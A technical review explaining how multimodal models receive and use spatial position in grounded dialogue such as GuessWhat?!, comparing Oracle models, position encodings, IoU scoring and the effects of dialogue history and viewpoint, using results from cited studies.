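# Why multimodal models rely on language priors and misjudge spatial position in grounded dialogue

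## Grounded dialogue, bounding boxes and language priors: the background

Grounded dialogue is conversation in which the speakers must tie their words to things in a shared image or scene. In one game of GuessWhat?!, a guessing game about photographs, a player had to find one cow in a picture of several. After learning that the hidden object was a cow, but not the big one in the middle, the player asked whether it was the cow on the left and was told no. The player then asked whether it was on the right, and whether it was the first cow near the viewer. Both answers were yes, which was enough to identify the cow.

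Whoever answered "no" about the left had to find the cows in the picture, know which of them was the target (the object a spatial question is about), and compare its position with the positions of the others. Some questions also name a landmark, an object used to locate the target, like the car in "Is it to the left of the blue car?". Localisation is saying where an object is, usually with a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle around the object. A relation judgment is saying where one object is relative to another. A system can be good at localisation and poor at relation judgments, or the reverse.

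Vision-language models, also called multimodal models in this report, are neural networks that take images and text and produce text or a classification. They often answer spatial questions from word statistics or typical layouts, even when the image shows something else. Finding out why requires tracing information about an object's position from the input to the answer.

### The rules of GuessWhat?!

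*GuessWhat?!* (de Vries, Pietquin and colleagues, 2016) introduced a two-player game as a testbed for dialogue about images. Both players see the same photograph from MS COCO, a large collection with an outline around each labelled object. The game picks one object at random and reveals it to one player, the Oracle. The other player, the questioner, asks yes/no questions, and the Oracle replies Yes, No or N/A (not applicable). N/A covers cases such as "Is he wearing glasses?" when the man's face is out of view. The questioner sees a list of objects only when it is time to guess, and wins by picking the right one. Each question carries a small penalty, so the best questions rule out half of the remaining candidates, as "is it on the left?" often does.

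Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, produced 155,280 dialogues with 821,889 question-answer pairs, covering 66,537 images and 134,073 objects. Each image contains three to twenty objects. Dialogues average 5.2 questions, and 84.6% end with the right object. The answers are 52.2% no, 45.6% yes and 2.2% N/A, so a model that always gives the same answer would be right at most about half the time.

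The Oracle's is the convenient role for studying position because the game gives the model the target, often as a bounding box, so the model only has to connect the question's words to that object. De Vries and colleagues also argued that a questioner looking for a hidden object will naturally ask about places and visible attributes, which makes the image more useful to consult than in ordinary question answering. *Modulating early visual processing by language* (2017) likewise describes the dataset as having very few common-sense questions that a player could answer without the picture.

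### Models that read regions and models that read patches

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these systems, divides a typical vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. The encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors called visual tokens. The language model generates text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text so far and on the visual tokens **v**:

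p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, **v**)

The picture is thus one of several things the answer is conditioned on. The words of the question make some answers more likely than others even before **v** is taken into account, which lets a language prior influence the answer.

Two generations of multimodal models differ in what a visual token represents. From about 2019 to 2021, the common design was region-based. *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) first runs an object detector over the image and keeps 36 detected objects. Each object is represented by 2,048 numbers that describe its appearance, plus the four coordinates of its bounding box. One stack of layers processes the objects, another processes the sentence, and a final stack lets the two exchange information through attention, in which each token takes a weighted mixture of the others. This gives the model a clear list of objects to refer to, but it receives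 nothing that the detector missed.

Most current models cut the image into small squares, called patches, and feed one vector per patch (or per block of patches) to a large language model. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes LLaVA-1.5, a simple and much-studied example. Its encoder produces a grid of 24 × 24 patches, and a small connecting network maps each one into the language model's input space, which makes 576 visual tokens. Qwen3-VL has the same three parts but merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token, according to its developer's report (Qwen, 2025). Neither model has a list of objects. To answer a question about one cow, the network has to identify which tokens belong to that cow, so the search for candidates moves inside the model, where it is harder to inspect.

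### Three routes by which position reaches a model

Attention on its own treats its inputs as an unordered set. Shuffling the image patches or detected objects would change the order of the results but not the result for each one. Models therefore need explicit position information, given as a vector made from box coordinates, as coordinates written in the text, or as an encoding of each patch's position.

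#### Box coordinates turned into a vector

This is the region-based route. LXMERT takes an object's appearance features f and its box coordinates p, passes each through its own learned linear layer, rescales both, and averages them:

f̂ = LayerNorm(W_F f + b_F)
p̂ = LayerNorm(W_P p + b_P)
v = (f̂ + p̂) / 2

The rescaling step (LayerNorm) keeps either part from dominating the other. The result v is a single vector of 768 numbers with no separate entries for position, so later layers have to recover position from the mixture. The box is the only explicit source of position, since the order of the objects in the list means nothing. *ImageBERT* (2020) describes another model of this type, which gives every detected region the same dummy place in the sequence.

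Models differ in which numbers they use to represent a bounding box. According to the survey in *Probing the Role of Positional Information in Vision-Language Models* (Rösch and Libovický, 2023), LXMERT and M4C use only the two corners (x1, y1, x2, y2). ViLBERT adds the share of the image that the box covers, and UNITER adds the object's area and the width and height of the image. De Vries and colleagues gave their Oracle model eight numbers: the two corners, the centre, and the width and height of the box. They scaled the coordinates to run from −1 to 1, with the origin at the centre of the image, so the sign of the horizontal centre shows whether the target lies in the left or the right half.

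Some systems with patch encoders still pass box information as vectors. *ReVA* (Senthil, 2026) describes one that appends the x and y position of every cell in the encoder's feature grid to that cell's 1,024 features. It then uses each box to crop the matching part of the grid and turns the crop into extra tokens, without putting the box itself in the prompt.

#### Coordinates written as text

Some multimodal models take a bounding box as ordinary text in the prompt. *Shikra* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) did this without any new vocabulary or special position encoder. The model reads and writes boxes as [xmin, ymin, xmax, ymax], with coordinates scaled to the size of the image and rounded to three decimals. A user can place a box anywhere in a sentence, for instance right after the word "jacket". Other systems use dedicated location tokens or wrap the numbers in special markers. Qwen3-VL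 scales coordinates to the range 0 to 1,000, which, according to Qwen, works better with images of different sizes and shapes.

With written coordinates, a user can point at something by typing its box, and the model can locate something by generating one. Hodan, Bhat and colleagues (2026) note in *BOP-Refer* that the Gemini, Claude, Gemma and Qwen families document box output and that recent GPT models return boxes when a prompt asks for pixel coordinates. However, "left of" then becomes a comparison between strings of digits. Senthil objects that such schemes make the language model process position as text when it could use visual evidence cropped from the location itself.

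#### The order or position code of image patches

A patch model that gets no boxes at all still has the grid. The visual encoder typically adds a learned position vector to each patch, so that a patch of brown hide in the top row and an identical one in the bottom row start out different. The language model then applies a position code of its own. The usual one is rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, set out in detail. Attention compares a query vector q from one token with a key vector k from another. RoPE splits both into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's place m in the sequence. When the two vectors meet, only the difference between the places is left:

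score(i, j) = qᵢᵀ R(mⱼ − mᵢ) kⱼ

where R stands for the rotation. In plain RoPE the places are a single running count, which suits text and fits images badly. Take a 24 × 24 grid read row by row. The patch to the right of a given patch sits at an offset of +1, and the patch directly below it at +24. But the last patch of one row and the first patch of the next are also +1 apart, although they lie at opposite edges of the picture.

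Multimodal RoPE (MRoPE), introduced with Qwen2-VL, replaces the single position count with three coordinates for time, height and width. Two patches a and b of the same image then differ by (0, h_b − h_a, w_b − w_a). A patch's right-hand neighbour is at offset (0, 0, 1), and the patch below it is at (0, 1, 0). In a grid 24 patches wide, the offset from the last patch of one row to the first patch of the next is (0, 1, −23), so this pair no longer has the same offset as two horizontal neighbours.

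We can compare the routes using a hypothetical photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high, in which a cow's bounding box runs from (64, 120) to (256, 360).

| Route | What the model receives about the cow's position |
|---|---|
| Vector, as in the Oracle of de Vries and colleagues | (−0.8, −0.5, −0.2, 0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.6, 1.0) |
| Text, as in Shikra | [0.100, 0.250, 0.400, 0.750] |
| Text, on Qwen3-VL's scale | [100, 250, 400, 750] |
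| Patch code, 24 × 24 grid | No box; the cow falls in columns 3 to 10 and rows 7 to 18, and each of those patches has its own code |

### Priors, and the tests that expose them

A *language prior* is an expectation about the answer that comes from text statistics and not from the image. For example, a model says yes to "Is the cup on the table?" because sentences usually put cups on tables. A *layout prior* is an expectation about where a kind of object usually appears in an image. Rösch and Libovický's examples are sky, usually at the top of a photograph, and shoes, usually at the bottom. A model can learn a layout prior from images alone and needs only to recognise the object to apply it. The two priors are hard to separate in practice because a question that names the sky triggers both.

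Blind tests and contrast pairs are two of the four kinds of test that recur in the literature. In a *blind test*, the model gets the question without the image, or without the part under study. Qwen used one to filter training data, discarding mathematics problems with pictures that a text-only model had solved. A *contrast pair* consists of two test items that differ in one detail, so that only a model using that detail gets both right. For instance, Rösch and Libovický changed "background" to "foreground" in a caption about a student at her desk with a computer screen glowing in the background.

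The other two examine the network more closely. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a frozen model's internal vectors to test whether they contain certain information, such as which of two objects lies further left. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not whether the model uses it to answer. An *ablation* removes or scrambles part of the input or the network to see whether the answer changes, as when de Vries and colleagues trained versions of their Oracle with and without the target's box. The timing matters because a model trained without boxes can learn to use other information instead, whereas scrambling the boxes given to an already trained model shows whether that model relied on them.

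### Measuring overlap between boxes

Researchers score localisation by comparing the model's box with the true one. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

*VerifIoU* (2024) works through a case with a predicted box of area 6, a true box of area 9 and a shared area of 1. A predicted box at (0, 0, 3, 2) and a true box at (2, 1, 5, 4) would have those areas. The shared rectangle takes the larger of the two left edges, the larger of the two top edges, the smaller right edge and the smaller bottom edge, which gives (2, 1, 3, 2), an area of 1. Adding the areas of the two boxes counts the shared part twice, so the union is 6 + 9 − 1 = 14. The IoU is the shared area divided by the union, which is 1/14, or about 0.07.

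IoU is a strict measure. Sliding the true box sideways by one unit, a third of its width, leaves an overlap of 6 with the original and a union of 12, so the IoU drops to 0.5. In many benchmarks, 0.5 is the lowest score that counts as a hit. Hodan and colleagues average over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

A model with a poor IoU can still judge a spatial relation correctly, though. If the picture in the *VerifIoU* case were ten units wide, the predicted and true boxes would both lie entirely in its left half. A model with that prediction would fail any localisation benchmark but would still answer the question "is it on the left?" correctly.

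### Four claims to keep apart

A model that says a cow is on the left when it is on the right may never have received the cow's position. An Oracle given only the question and the word "cow" lacks this information, as does a model whose encoder lost the layout when it compressed the whole image into a single vector. Further training on spatial questions cannot fix this unless the input also changes.

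A different claim is that the model has the position but does not use it. The coordinates may be in the prompt, or a probe may recover them from the middle layers, yet moving the box does not change the answer. The fault then lies somewhere between the stored information and the output, so more precise coordinates would not help.

Sometimes a model uses position but needs only a coarse version of it. Most questions about left and right can be answered with little more than the object's centre, so a model given only the centre may do as well as one given all four box coordinates. If an ablation reduces the box to its centre and the results don't change, a reader may wrongly conclude that the model ignores position altogether.

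The remaining claim is that the model answered from a prior instead of from the object's position. This can be true whether the model never received the position or received it and didn't use it, so evidence for the claim does not decide between those two explanations. A model can also rely on a prior and answer correctly. If it always puts the sky above the shoes, it will be right about nearly every photograph, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures will look the same as that of a model that checked. Telling the two models apart requires pictures in which the usual layout fails, or contrast pairs in which the habitual answer is wrong for one of the pair.

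## What the answering models in GuessWhat?! based their answers on

The best Oracle that de Vries and colleagues built for GuessWhat?! received no image. It answered from the question, the name of the target's category and the target's bounding box. Later researchers adopted it as the standard answering model, usually citing the 2017 conference version of the paper. Because it had so few inputs, readers can work out fairly exactly what its answers could be based on.

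The scores below all come from older models, mostly small recurrent networks and LXMERT, a region-based model from 2019, so they don't indicate what current models can do.

### The baseline Oracle, step by step

When the target is a boat and the question is "Is it the boat to the left of the car?", the model looks up a learned vector for each word and feeds the vectors into an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates an internal state after each word. The final state represents the whole question. The model also looks up a vector for the category label "boat" in a second table.

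The box needs a little arithmetic. Suppose the photograph is 640 pixels wide and 480 high, and the boat's box runs from (400, 240) to (560, 300). On the Oracle's scale of −1 to 1, the coordinates become:

x′ = 2x/640 − 1
y′ = 2y/480 − 1

The left edge becomes 2 · 400/640 − 1 = 0.25 and the right edge 0.75. The top edge becomes 0 and the bottom edge 0.25. The centre is then (0.5, 0.125), the width 0.5 and the height 0.25, so the full vector is

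x_spatial = (0.25, 0, 0.75, 0.25, 0.5, 0.125, 0.5, 0.25)

The last four numbers can be computed from the first four, so they add no information, but they reduce the computation the network has to do. For instance, the sign of the fifth number is nearly enough to answer "is it on the right?"

The model joins the three vectors end to end, passes them through a small network with one hidden layer, and ends with a softmax, which turns the output into probabilities for Yes, No and N/A:

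p(a | q, c, x_spatial) = softmax(MLP([e_q ; e_c ; x_spatial]))

Here e_q is the question's vector and e_c the category's. Training raises the probability of the answer that the human Oracle gave.

### What each input added

De Vries and colleagues trained versions of this network on every combination of five inputs: the question, the category, the coordinates, a crop of the target and the full image. To represent the crop and the image as vectors, they used the last-layer output of VGG, a pretrained image classifier. The table shows error rates on the test set for each combination with and without the full image.

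| Inputs | Without the full image | With the full image |
|---|---|---|
| None (always "no") | 50.9% | 46.7% |
| Question | 41.2% | 39.8% |
| Question, coordinates | 31.3% | 32.5% |
| Question, crop | 29.2% | 30.0% |
| Question, category | 25.7% | 27.4% |
| Question, coordinates, crop | 26.2% | 27.9% |
| Question, category, crop | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Question, category, coordinates | **21.5%** | 23.5% |
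| Question, category, coordinates, crop | 22.1% | 23.3% |

The question-only model receives neither the image nor any information about the target object, yet it answers 58.8% of questions correctly, about ten points more than a model that always answers "no". De Vries and colleagues guess that this bias comes from questions about over-represented categories, or about objects that nobody had outlined in the image and that therefore could never be the target.

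The network used the box coordinates, since adding them reduced its error in every comparison. They cut the error by 9.9 percentage points when added to the question alone, and by 4.2 points when added to the question and category, which is about a sixth of the errors the network made without them.

The full image helped only when the model had no other information about the target. Once the model had the category, the box or the crop, adding the image raised the test error by 0.8 to 2.0 points in all seven comparisons. The image was represented by the last layer of a VGG classifier, which holds a score for each kind of object it can recognise. These scores give a rough list of what the photograph contains, but little information about where anything is and none about which object is the target. The layout of the scene therefore probably never reached the answering network in usable form.

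The crop mostly repeated information already in the category label. Adding it to the best model lowered the training error from 17.2% to 16.1% but raised the test error from 21.5% to 22.1%, a sign of overfitting.

In *Modulating early visual processing by language*, from the same group, the crop did help once the question could adjust the image network by shifting and rescaling its internal feature maps. With unmodified features, adding the crop to the category and box again raised the error, from 21.5% to 22.55%. With the question-adjusted features, the error fell to 19.52%. But the crop covered only the target, so a car outside the boat's box was still missing from the input.

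### Relational questions without the landmark

An overall error rate doesn't show which kinds of question a model gets wrong, so *They Are Not All Alike* (Testoni, Greco and colleagues, 2020) sorts the test set's spatial questions by what is needed to answer them. Absolute questions concern only the target's place in the picture ("Is it the one on the left?"). Relational questions locate the target relative to a landmark ("Is it the pen behind the PC?"), and group questions involve a number or an order ("Is it among the 4 women?"). A program sorted the questions by keywords and parts of speech, so some are misclassified. "Can you sleep on it?" counts as spatial, for example, and falls into a fourth class, "other". Of the 29,845 purely spatial questions, 31.9% were relational, 31.8% absolute, 17.3% group and 19.0% other.

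They compared three models, all trained on games that the human players had won:

- The LSTM model is the 2017 baseline, with question, category and coordinates.
- V-LSTM keeps the question and the coordinates, drops the category, and adds vectors for the full image and the crop from ResNet-152, a newer image classifier.
- LXMERT receives the question and 36 image regions, each with its box, and the target's crop takes the 36th place. It gets no category label.

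They also trained a copy of LXMERT from scratch, without the pretraining on other image-and-text tasks that the standard version has.

| Accuracy on | LSTM (no image) | V-LSTM (image, no category) | LXMERT from scratch | LXMERT pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 75.94% | 72.70% | 77.41% | 82.21% |
| Questions about object type | 93.37% | 83.24% | 88.64% | 91.09% |
| Questions mentioning colour | 61.64% | 68.06% | 70.51% | 76.42% |
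| All spatial questions | 67.30% | 66.40% | 71.31% | 77.00% |
| Absolute | 76.4% | 75.2% | 80.5% | 83.4% |
| Relational | 67.1% | 63.5% | 69.6% | 77.2% |
| Group | 63.3% | 62.8% | 68.4% | 71.6% |

The LSTM model scored 67.1% on relational questions without access to any landmark. In the boat example, the right answer to "Is it the boat to the left of the car?" is yes if the car stands at the right edge of the photograph and no if it stands at the left edge. The question, the label "boat" and the eight numbers are identical in both cases, so the model must give the same answer to both and get one wrong. On a test made only of such contrast pairs, it would score exactly 50%, however long it trained.

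The model's 67.1% accuracy on real questions must therefore come from the inputs it did have, which can help in three ways. First, some wordings get one answer more often than the other. Second, the target's category can determine the answer. If the question is whether the target is a pen behind a computer and the target is a cat, the answer is no wherever the computer is. Third, the target's box supports a guess from typical layouts. An object near the left edge of a picture has very little to its left, and a cup halfway up the frame is quite likely on a table. Using the category this way is sound reasoning, while the other two rely on priors, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate the three.

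The Oracle's 67.1% accuracy is about 15 points higher than it would score by always answering "no", since 52.2% of answers across the whole dataset are "no". That comparison may overstate the model's performance, because the odds of a "yes" change during a game. In *"Yes" and "No"*, Greco, Testoni and Bernardi report that the last answer was "yes" in 16,366 successful test games and "no" in 2,350. The Oracle does not receive the turn number, but it could partly infer it from the wording, since players tend to open with questions like "Is it a person?" and ask about places and colours later. A fixed answer might therefore do better than 52% on relational questions. Testoni and colleagues do not give the yes/no split for each question type, so the true baseline is unknown.

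### An ignored image, not ignored coordinates

The near-tie on spatial questions, 67.30% against 66.40%, suggests that V-LSTM got no benefit from the picture on questions where the picture should have mattered. It doesn't show that the models disregard position, because both recurrent models received the same coordinates and the experiment didn't test either one without them. The 2017 ablation had already found that coordinates lower the error.

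V-LSTM both adds the image and removes the object category, so comparing it with the baseline doesn't isolate the effect of the image. Without the category, its accuracy fell by ten points on questions about object type, and the same loss may hide some gain from the image on relational questions. V-LSTM did make some use of the image, since its accuracy on colour questions rose by 6.42 points. A plausible reason the results differ between colour and relational questions is that compressing an image into one vector preserves colour but not layout. Testoni and colleagues cite Kelleher and Dobnik's argument that image networks of this kind discard location when they pool their features, and keep only rough relative positions. If that is right, the input lacked the landmark's position, and better training of the answering network would not have recovered it.

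LXMERT receives the landmark if its object detector found it. Its lead over the baseline is largest on relational questions, at 10.1 points, against 7.0 on absolute and 8.3 on group questions. Having the landmark in the input was not enough to produce this lead, because a copy trained from scratch with the same regions beat the baseline by only 2.5 points on relational questions. Pretraining added the other 7.6. On absolute questions, the architecture and its inputs contributed more than pretraining, 4.1 points against 2.9. A second transformer-based Oracle, in *An Empirical Study on the Generalization Power of Neural Representations* (2021), reached almost the same overall accuracy, 82.22%.

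Testoni and colleagues examined the attention of LXMERT's summary token, whose vector feeds the final classifier. They counted the image regions that received more than 0.05 of that attention. An even spread over 36 regions would give each about 0.03. In the first of the five layers that link language to vision, the count was around four for all types of question. By the last layer, it had dropped to 1.3 for absolute questions, 1.9 for group questions and 2.2 for relational ones. For "is it the bus on the left?", the target received 0.64 of the attention and the left-hand bus 0.13. For "is the boat next to a car?", the boat and the car in question each received 0.12.

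This is roughly what one would hope for, with attention on the target alone for an absolute question and on the target plus a landmark for a relational one. It is still weak evidence about how the model reached its answers, because attention weights show which regions the network mixed in, and a region can get a large weight without changing the output. A more direct test would be to delete the car's region and check whether the answer changes.

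A manual review of a fifth of LXMERT's errors on spatial questions gives some idea of what remained hard. Apart from questions that depend on earlier turns, trouble came from:

- targets and landmarks whose boxes overlap ("is it the clock behind the person?")
- landmarks without clear borders ("is it on the water?")
- "near", which gives no direction
- depth, which was harder than left and right
- counting past three, as in "seventh bus from the left?"

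### Questioners trained against a weak Oracle

A model that learns by playing with an Oracle picks up the Oracle's blind spots. In *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems*, Strub, de Vries and colleagues (2017) first trained three networks on human games: the Oracle, a question generator, and a Guesser that picks the object at the end. They then froze the Oracle and the Guesser and trained the question generator through play. It asks up to eight questions, the Oracle answers each, and the Guesser chooses an object. A correct choice earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and a policy gradient method makes the word choices of rewarded games more likely. The reward does not favour varied questions or ones that a person would find natural.

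The generator shifted towards questions about object categories and absolute positions, which Strub and colleagues noted the Oracle could be expected to answer correctly. *Beyond task success* (Shekhar, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2018) measured this shift by running the released model on the test set. The model won 56.3% of games, compared with 40.7% for the generator trained only to imitate people, but it repeated a question word for word in 96.47% of its games. In one game about a picture of doughnuts, it established that the target was a doughnut, then asked "is it in top?" four times in a row and lost.

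*On the role of effective and referring questions in GuessWhat?!* (Mazuecos, Testoni and colleagues, 2020) reports the baseline Oracle's accuracy on human questions alongside the share of each question type that people and models ask. A question can count under several types.

| Question type | Oracle accuracy | Asked by humans | Asked by imitation model | Asked by reinforcement model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
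| Object category | 94% | 38.12% | 49.00% | 24.00% |
| Location | 67% | 40.00% | 47.25% | 74.80% |
| Action | 65% | 7.59% | 1.34% | 0.66% |
| Colour | 63% | 15.50% | 2.75% | 0.12% |
| Size | 60% | 1.38% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Under reinforcement, colour questions almost disappeared and location questions took their place. The generator also moved away from category questions, which the Oracle answers best. After "is it a donut? yes", another category question adds nothing, and the Oracle's only other information about the target is its box. The Oracle's 67% accuracy on location questions is an average over easy and hard ones. Testoni and colleagues' 76.4% on absolute questions is closer to what "is it on the left?" would get. The hardest location questions were about order, such as "the third counting from the left?", and the Oracle answered 58% of them correctly. They make up 8% of human questions,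 and the reinforcement model never asked them. So two models can improve at this game together while rarely using questions that depend on other objects, which the Oracle has no information about.

Like the Oracle, the Guesser represents each candidate object by category and coordinates, so even a correct answer about colour would do little to help it choose. Shekhar and colleagues therefore name both models as a likely cause of the heavy use of location questions. Repeated questions also have causes other than the Oracle. The imitation model, which was never trained against the Oracle, repeated questions in 93.5% of games. *Divide-and-Conquer* (Cai, Han and Wang, 2025) kept an Oracle of the 2017 design and added a reward for questions that split the remaining candidates in half, and the rate of repeated questions fell from 66.64% to 25.87%.

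Mazuecos, Blackburn and Benotti (2021), in *The impact of answers in referential visual dialog*, measured how wrong answers affect the Guesser's success. They kept the human questions from successful test games, replaced the human answers with those of different Oracles, and passed the dialogues to one fixed Guesser. The Oracle without category or crop got 31.73% of answers wrong, and the Guesser then found the target in 46.9% of games. Adding the category changed these figures to 22.03% and 59.4%. LXMERT got only 16.05% of answers wrong, but the Guesser's success rose only to 59.7%, compared with 62.2% with the human answers. This may be partly because LXMERT's extra correct answers concern colours and relations, which this Guesser can hardly use. Mazuecos and colleagues left for later work whether new question generators trained against the better Oracle would ask richer questions.

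Cai and colleagues also tested a general-purpose model, GPT-4-vision-preview, which is now several generations old. It won 48.14% of games, fewer than the small specialised networks, and they suspect weak spatial reasoning. Because the same model asked, answered and guessed, the score doesn't show which of the three went wrong.

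## What dialogue adds: missing history, viewpoint and shared knowledge

The Oracle models described so far answered each GuessWhat?! question without using the earlier dialogue. But players shorten their questions as the game goes on, and the words they leave out often determine what "left" or "middle" refers to. Speakers may also look at a scene from different sides, or know different things about it. In all these cases, a model can have the correct bounding box for every object and still lack the information it needs to answer.

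### "In the middle?" as a first and as a fifth question

Testoni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game about a picture of oranges. The questioner established that the target was a fruit, and then that it was one of the oranges. The next questions were "Is it to our right?" (no), "In the middle?" (no) and "The last single one?" (yes). LXMERT wrongly answered "yes" to "In the middle?". That answer would have been correct if the question had come first, because the target was in the middle of the photograph. By the fifth turn, however, "the middle" meant the middle of the group of oranges, and the target wasn't there.

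Suppose a photograph is 640 pixels wide and three oranges have their centres at x = 320, 440 and 560, with the first as the target. The target is in the middle of the image (640/2 = 320) but 120 pixels to the left of the middle of the group. The Oracle receives the same coordinates for the target at every turn, so its input does not show whether a position is meant relative to the image or to the group. "The last single one" requires even more context, since it identifies an orange only for a listener who knows that the search has been moving from right to left.

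Testoni and colleagues manually reviewed LXMERT's spatial errors and traced about half of those on absolute and group questions to missing history. Relational questions had fewer such errors, perhaps because they usually name a landmark. The questions that depended on history rarely contained a pronoun referring to an earlier turn. More often the player left words out, which makes these questions hard to find automatically and easy to misread. For example, an annotator who sees only the picture and the question "in the middle?" can confidently give the wrong answer.

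### Trigger and zoomer questions

Dong, Testoni and colleagues (2021) set out to collect such cases in *Visually Grounded Follow-up Questions*. In their terms, a *trigger* is a question that singles out a group, and a *zoomer* is a spatial question that then picks out members of that group. In a game about mandarins, the trigger was "Are there two of them on the branch?" and the zoomer was "Is it the top one?" The answer to the zoomer was yes, although the target was not at the top of the photograph.

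They started from the 13,024 test games whose picture contained several objects of the target's category. In these games, a program found 1,428 pairs in which a group or colour question was answered "yes" and followed directly by a group or absolute question. The four authors then checked up to 200 pairs of each type, with two people judging each pair. They discarded unclear items and any pair whose second question a reader could interpret without the first. Pairs of a colour question and an absolute question yielded too few usable cases. Of the 545 pairs they checked from the other three types, they kept 271, or about half, as clear examples of questions that depend on the dialogue history.

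Dong and colleagues ran the Oracles with the question alone and then with the previous question and answer added. The table gives LXMERT's accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Questions | Question only | With previous turn |
|---|---|---|
| All questions in these games (57,241) | 82.40% | 82.79% |
| Extracted absolute zoomers (919) | 74.21% | 74.43% |
| Extracted group zoomers (509) | 70.01% | 71.12% |
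| Checked by hand: group, then group (103) | 65.84% | 66.34% |
| Checked by hand: colour, then group (61) | 71.58% | 74.32% |
| Checked by hand: group, then absolute (107) | 76.95% | 76.63% |

None of LXMERT's gains on the zoomers was statistically significant. The largest, 2.74 points on 61 questions, amounts to fewer than two questions, so the hand-checked sets are too small to rule out a modest benefit. The attention weights also suggest that LXMERT made little use of the extra text, since those on the previous turn were no higher for history-dependent questions than for others. The baseline LSTM improved significantly on absolute zoomers, from 60.57% to 64.09%, but still scored well below LXMERT.

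A model without the trigger still answers most zoomers correctly because, as the Oracle, it is given the target. If the target is a red lamp at the right edge of a picture, "Is it the first one from the right?" has a likely answer whichever lamps the questioner has in mind. Dong and colleagues still counted such questions as history-dependent, reasoning that the trigger makes the answer more certain. Accuracy is therefore an imprecise measure of whether a model has understood the question.

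### Two older tests of dialogue as an input

In GuessWhat?!, a model can rely on the target's category, but in the OneCommon game it can't. Two players each see seven dots that differ only in position, shade and size. Four to six of the dots are visible to both players, who must agree on one of them. Udagawa, Yamazaki and Aizawa (2020), in *A Linguistic Analysis of Visually Grounded Dialogues Based on Spatial Expressions*, marked 4,300 spatial relations in 600 OneCommon dialogues. In about 15% of the relations, the landmark appeared only in an earlier utterance.

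They also trained a small network to work out which dots each phrase referred to, and checked whether its choices fitted the spatial words. For "left", the chosen target had to have a smaller x-coordinate than the landmark, or lie in the left half of the view if the speaker gave no landmark. The network's choices satisfied 65.5% of the direction relations, compared with 95.5% for human annotations and 64.1% for a version of the network without coordinates. Removing the dots' shade cut the score on shade comparisons from 74.8% to 49.2%. The network had each dot's exact position but made almost no use of it for direction words. It used position somewhat more elsewhere, since removing the coordinates lowered the share of phrases for which it found exactly the right dots from 54.9% to 49.8%.

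In *Where Are You?* (Hahn, Krantz and colleagues, 2020), an Observer moved through a 3D model of a building and described it in a chat, and a Locator with a top-down map had to find the Observer. A network then read the finished dialogue and marked a point on the map, and a guess within three metres counted as a success. The researchers removed the dialogue in one test and the map in another.

| Input to the network | Success in buildings not seen in training (validation set) |
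|---|---|
| Map and full dialogue | 45.6% |
| Map only | 32.1% |
| Dialogue only | 7.8% |
| Map and first half of the dialogue | 46.2% |
| Map and second half of the dialogue | 38.7% |
| Map and dialogue with its rounds shuffled | 44.9% |

Dialogue without the map gave almost no improvement over random guessing, which scored 7.0%. The map alone helped considerably, because Observers tended to end up in central, recognisable places, a layout prior that can be learned from maps. On the separate test set, the full network reached 32.7%, the map-only version 22.3% and human Locators 70.4%, even though the network was given the floor to search and the people were not. Shuffling the rounds lowered the score by less than a point, and the network did as well with the first half of the dialogue as with all of it. This suggests that it mostly matched room descriptions to the map and rarely followed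 how later turns narrowed the search.

### Pronouns and half-descriptions in current dialogue

In *MM-Conv*, Deichler, O'Regan and colleagues (2026) measured how much dialogue history helps more recent models. They recorded 6.7 hours of conversation in virtual apartments and linked 4,211 expressions to the objects the speakers meant. About half of the expressions were pronouns such as "it" or "that". In the localisation task, a model had to find the object given the speaker's view and an utterance. The history was up to five earlier utterances on the same topic or, failing that, the preceding 20 seconds of speech.

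People clicked on the object, and a click inside its bounding box counted as correct. Models had to meet a stricter criterion, producing a box with an IoU of at least 0.5, so the most useful comparison in the table is between the scores without and with history.

| Expression | People | Qwen2.5-VL | Florence-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description ("the black sofa in the corner") | 73.18% → 62.45% | 51.8% → 53.2% | 46.3% → 28.0% |
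| Partial description ("the yellowish one") | 47.93% → 60.99% | 22.5% → 29.6% | 16.3% → 21.6% |
| Pronoun | 37.43% → 55.42% | 5.9% → 30.4% | 9.2% → 25.8% |

History helped both people and Florence-2 with vague expressions but could hurt them with explicit ones. People scored 37% on pronouns without history, probably because the speaker's pointing hand was often in view. The models tended to put their box around the hand itself.

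Deichler and colleagues describe a trade-off in which extra context can slightly lower the match rate while making the boxes more precise. They measure precision as the average IoU over matched cases only. If history makes a model lose its most marginal matches, this average rises without any box improving, so selection may explain part of the gain.

Their other experiment is more informative about the cause. They gave Qwen2.5-VL the dialogue text without the image and had it rewrite each vague expression as an explicit one, such as "it" as "the wall painting". The rewritten phrase kept the right object in 83.4% of cases. A second step then located that phrase in the image. With Qwen2.5-VL doing both steps, accuracy on pronouns rose from 30.4% to 50.3%. Grounding DINO, an object detector that cannot follow a conversation, reached 56.7% on the rewritten phrases. So Qwen2.5-VL could work out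 what "it" meant from the history and could find the object once it had a name for it, but often failed when it had to do both at once.

### Whose left?

In the oranges game, the player asked whether the target was "to *our* right". The word "our" specifies a frame of reference, the viewpoint from which a speaker measures left and right. Both players were looking at the same photograph, so they shared a frame, whereas when two people face each other across a table, one person's right is the other's left.

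*Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) gives the example of a picture in which "the bag is to the left of the man" is true in the camera's frame and false in the man's own. Suppose he faces the camera. To work out his side, let x run to the viewer's right and y away from the viewer, and write the direction he faces as f = (f_x, f_y). His right-hand direction is then

r = (f_y, −f_x)

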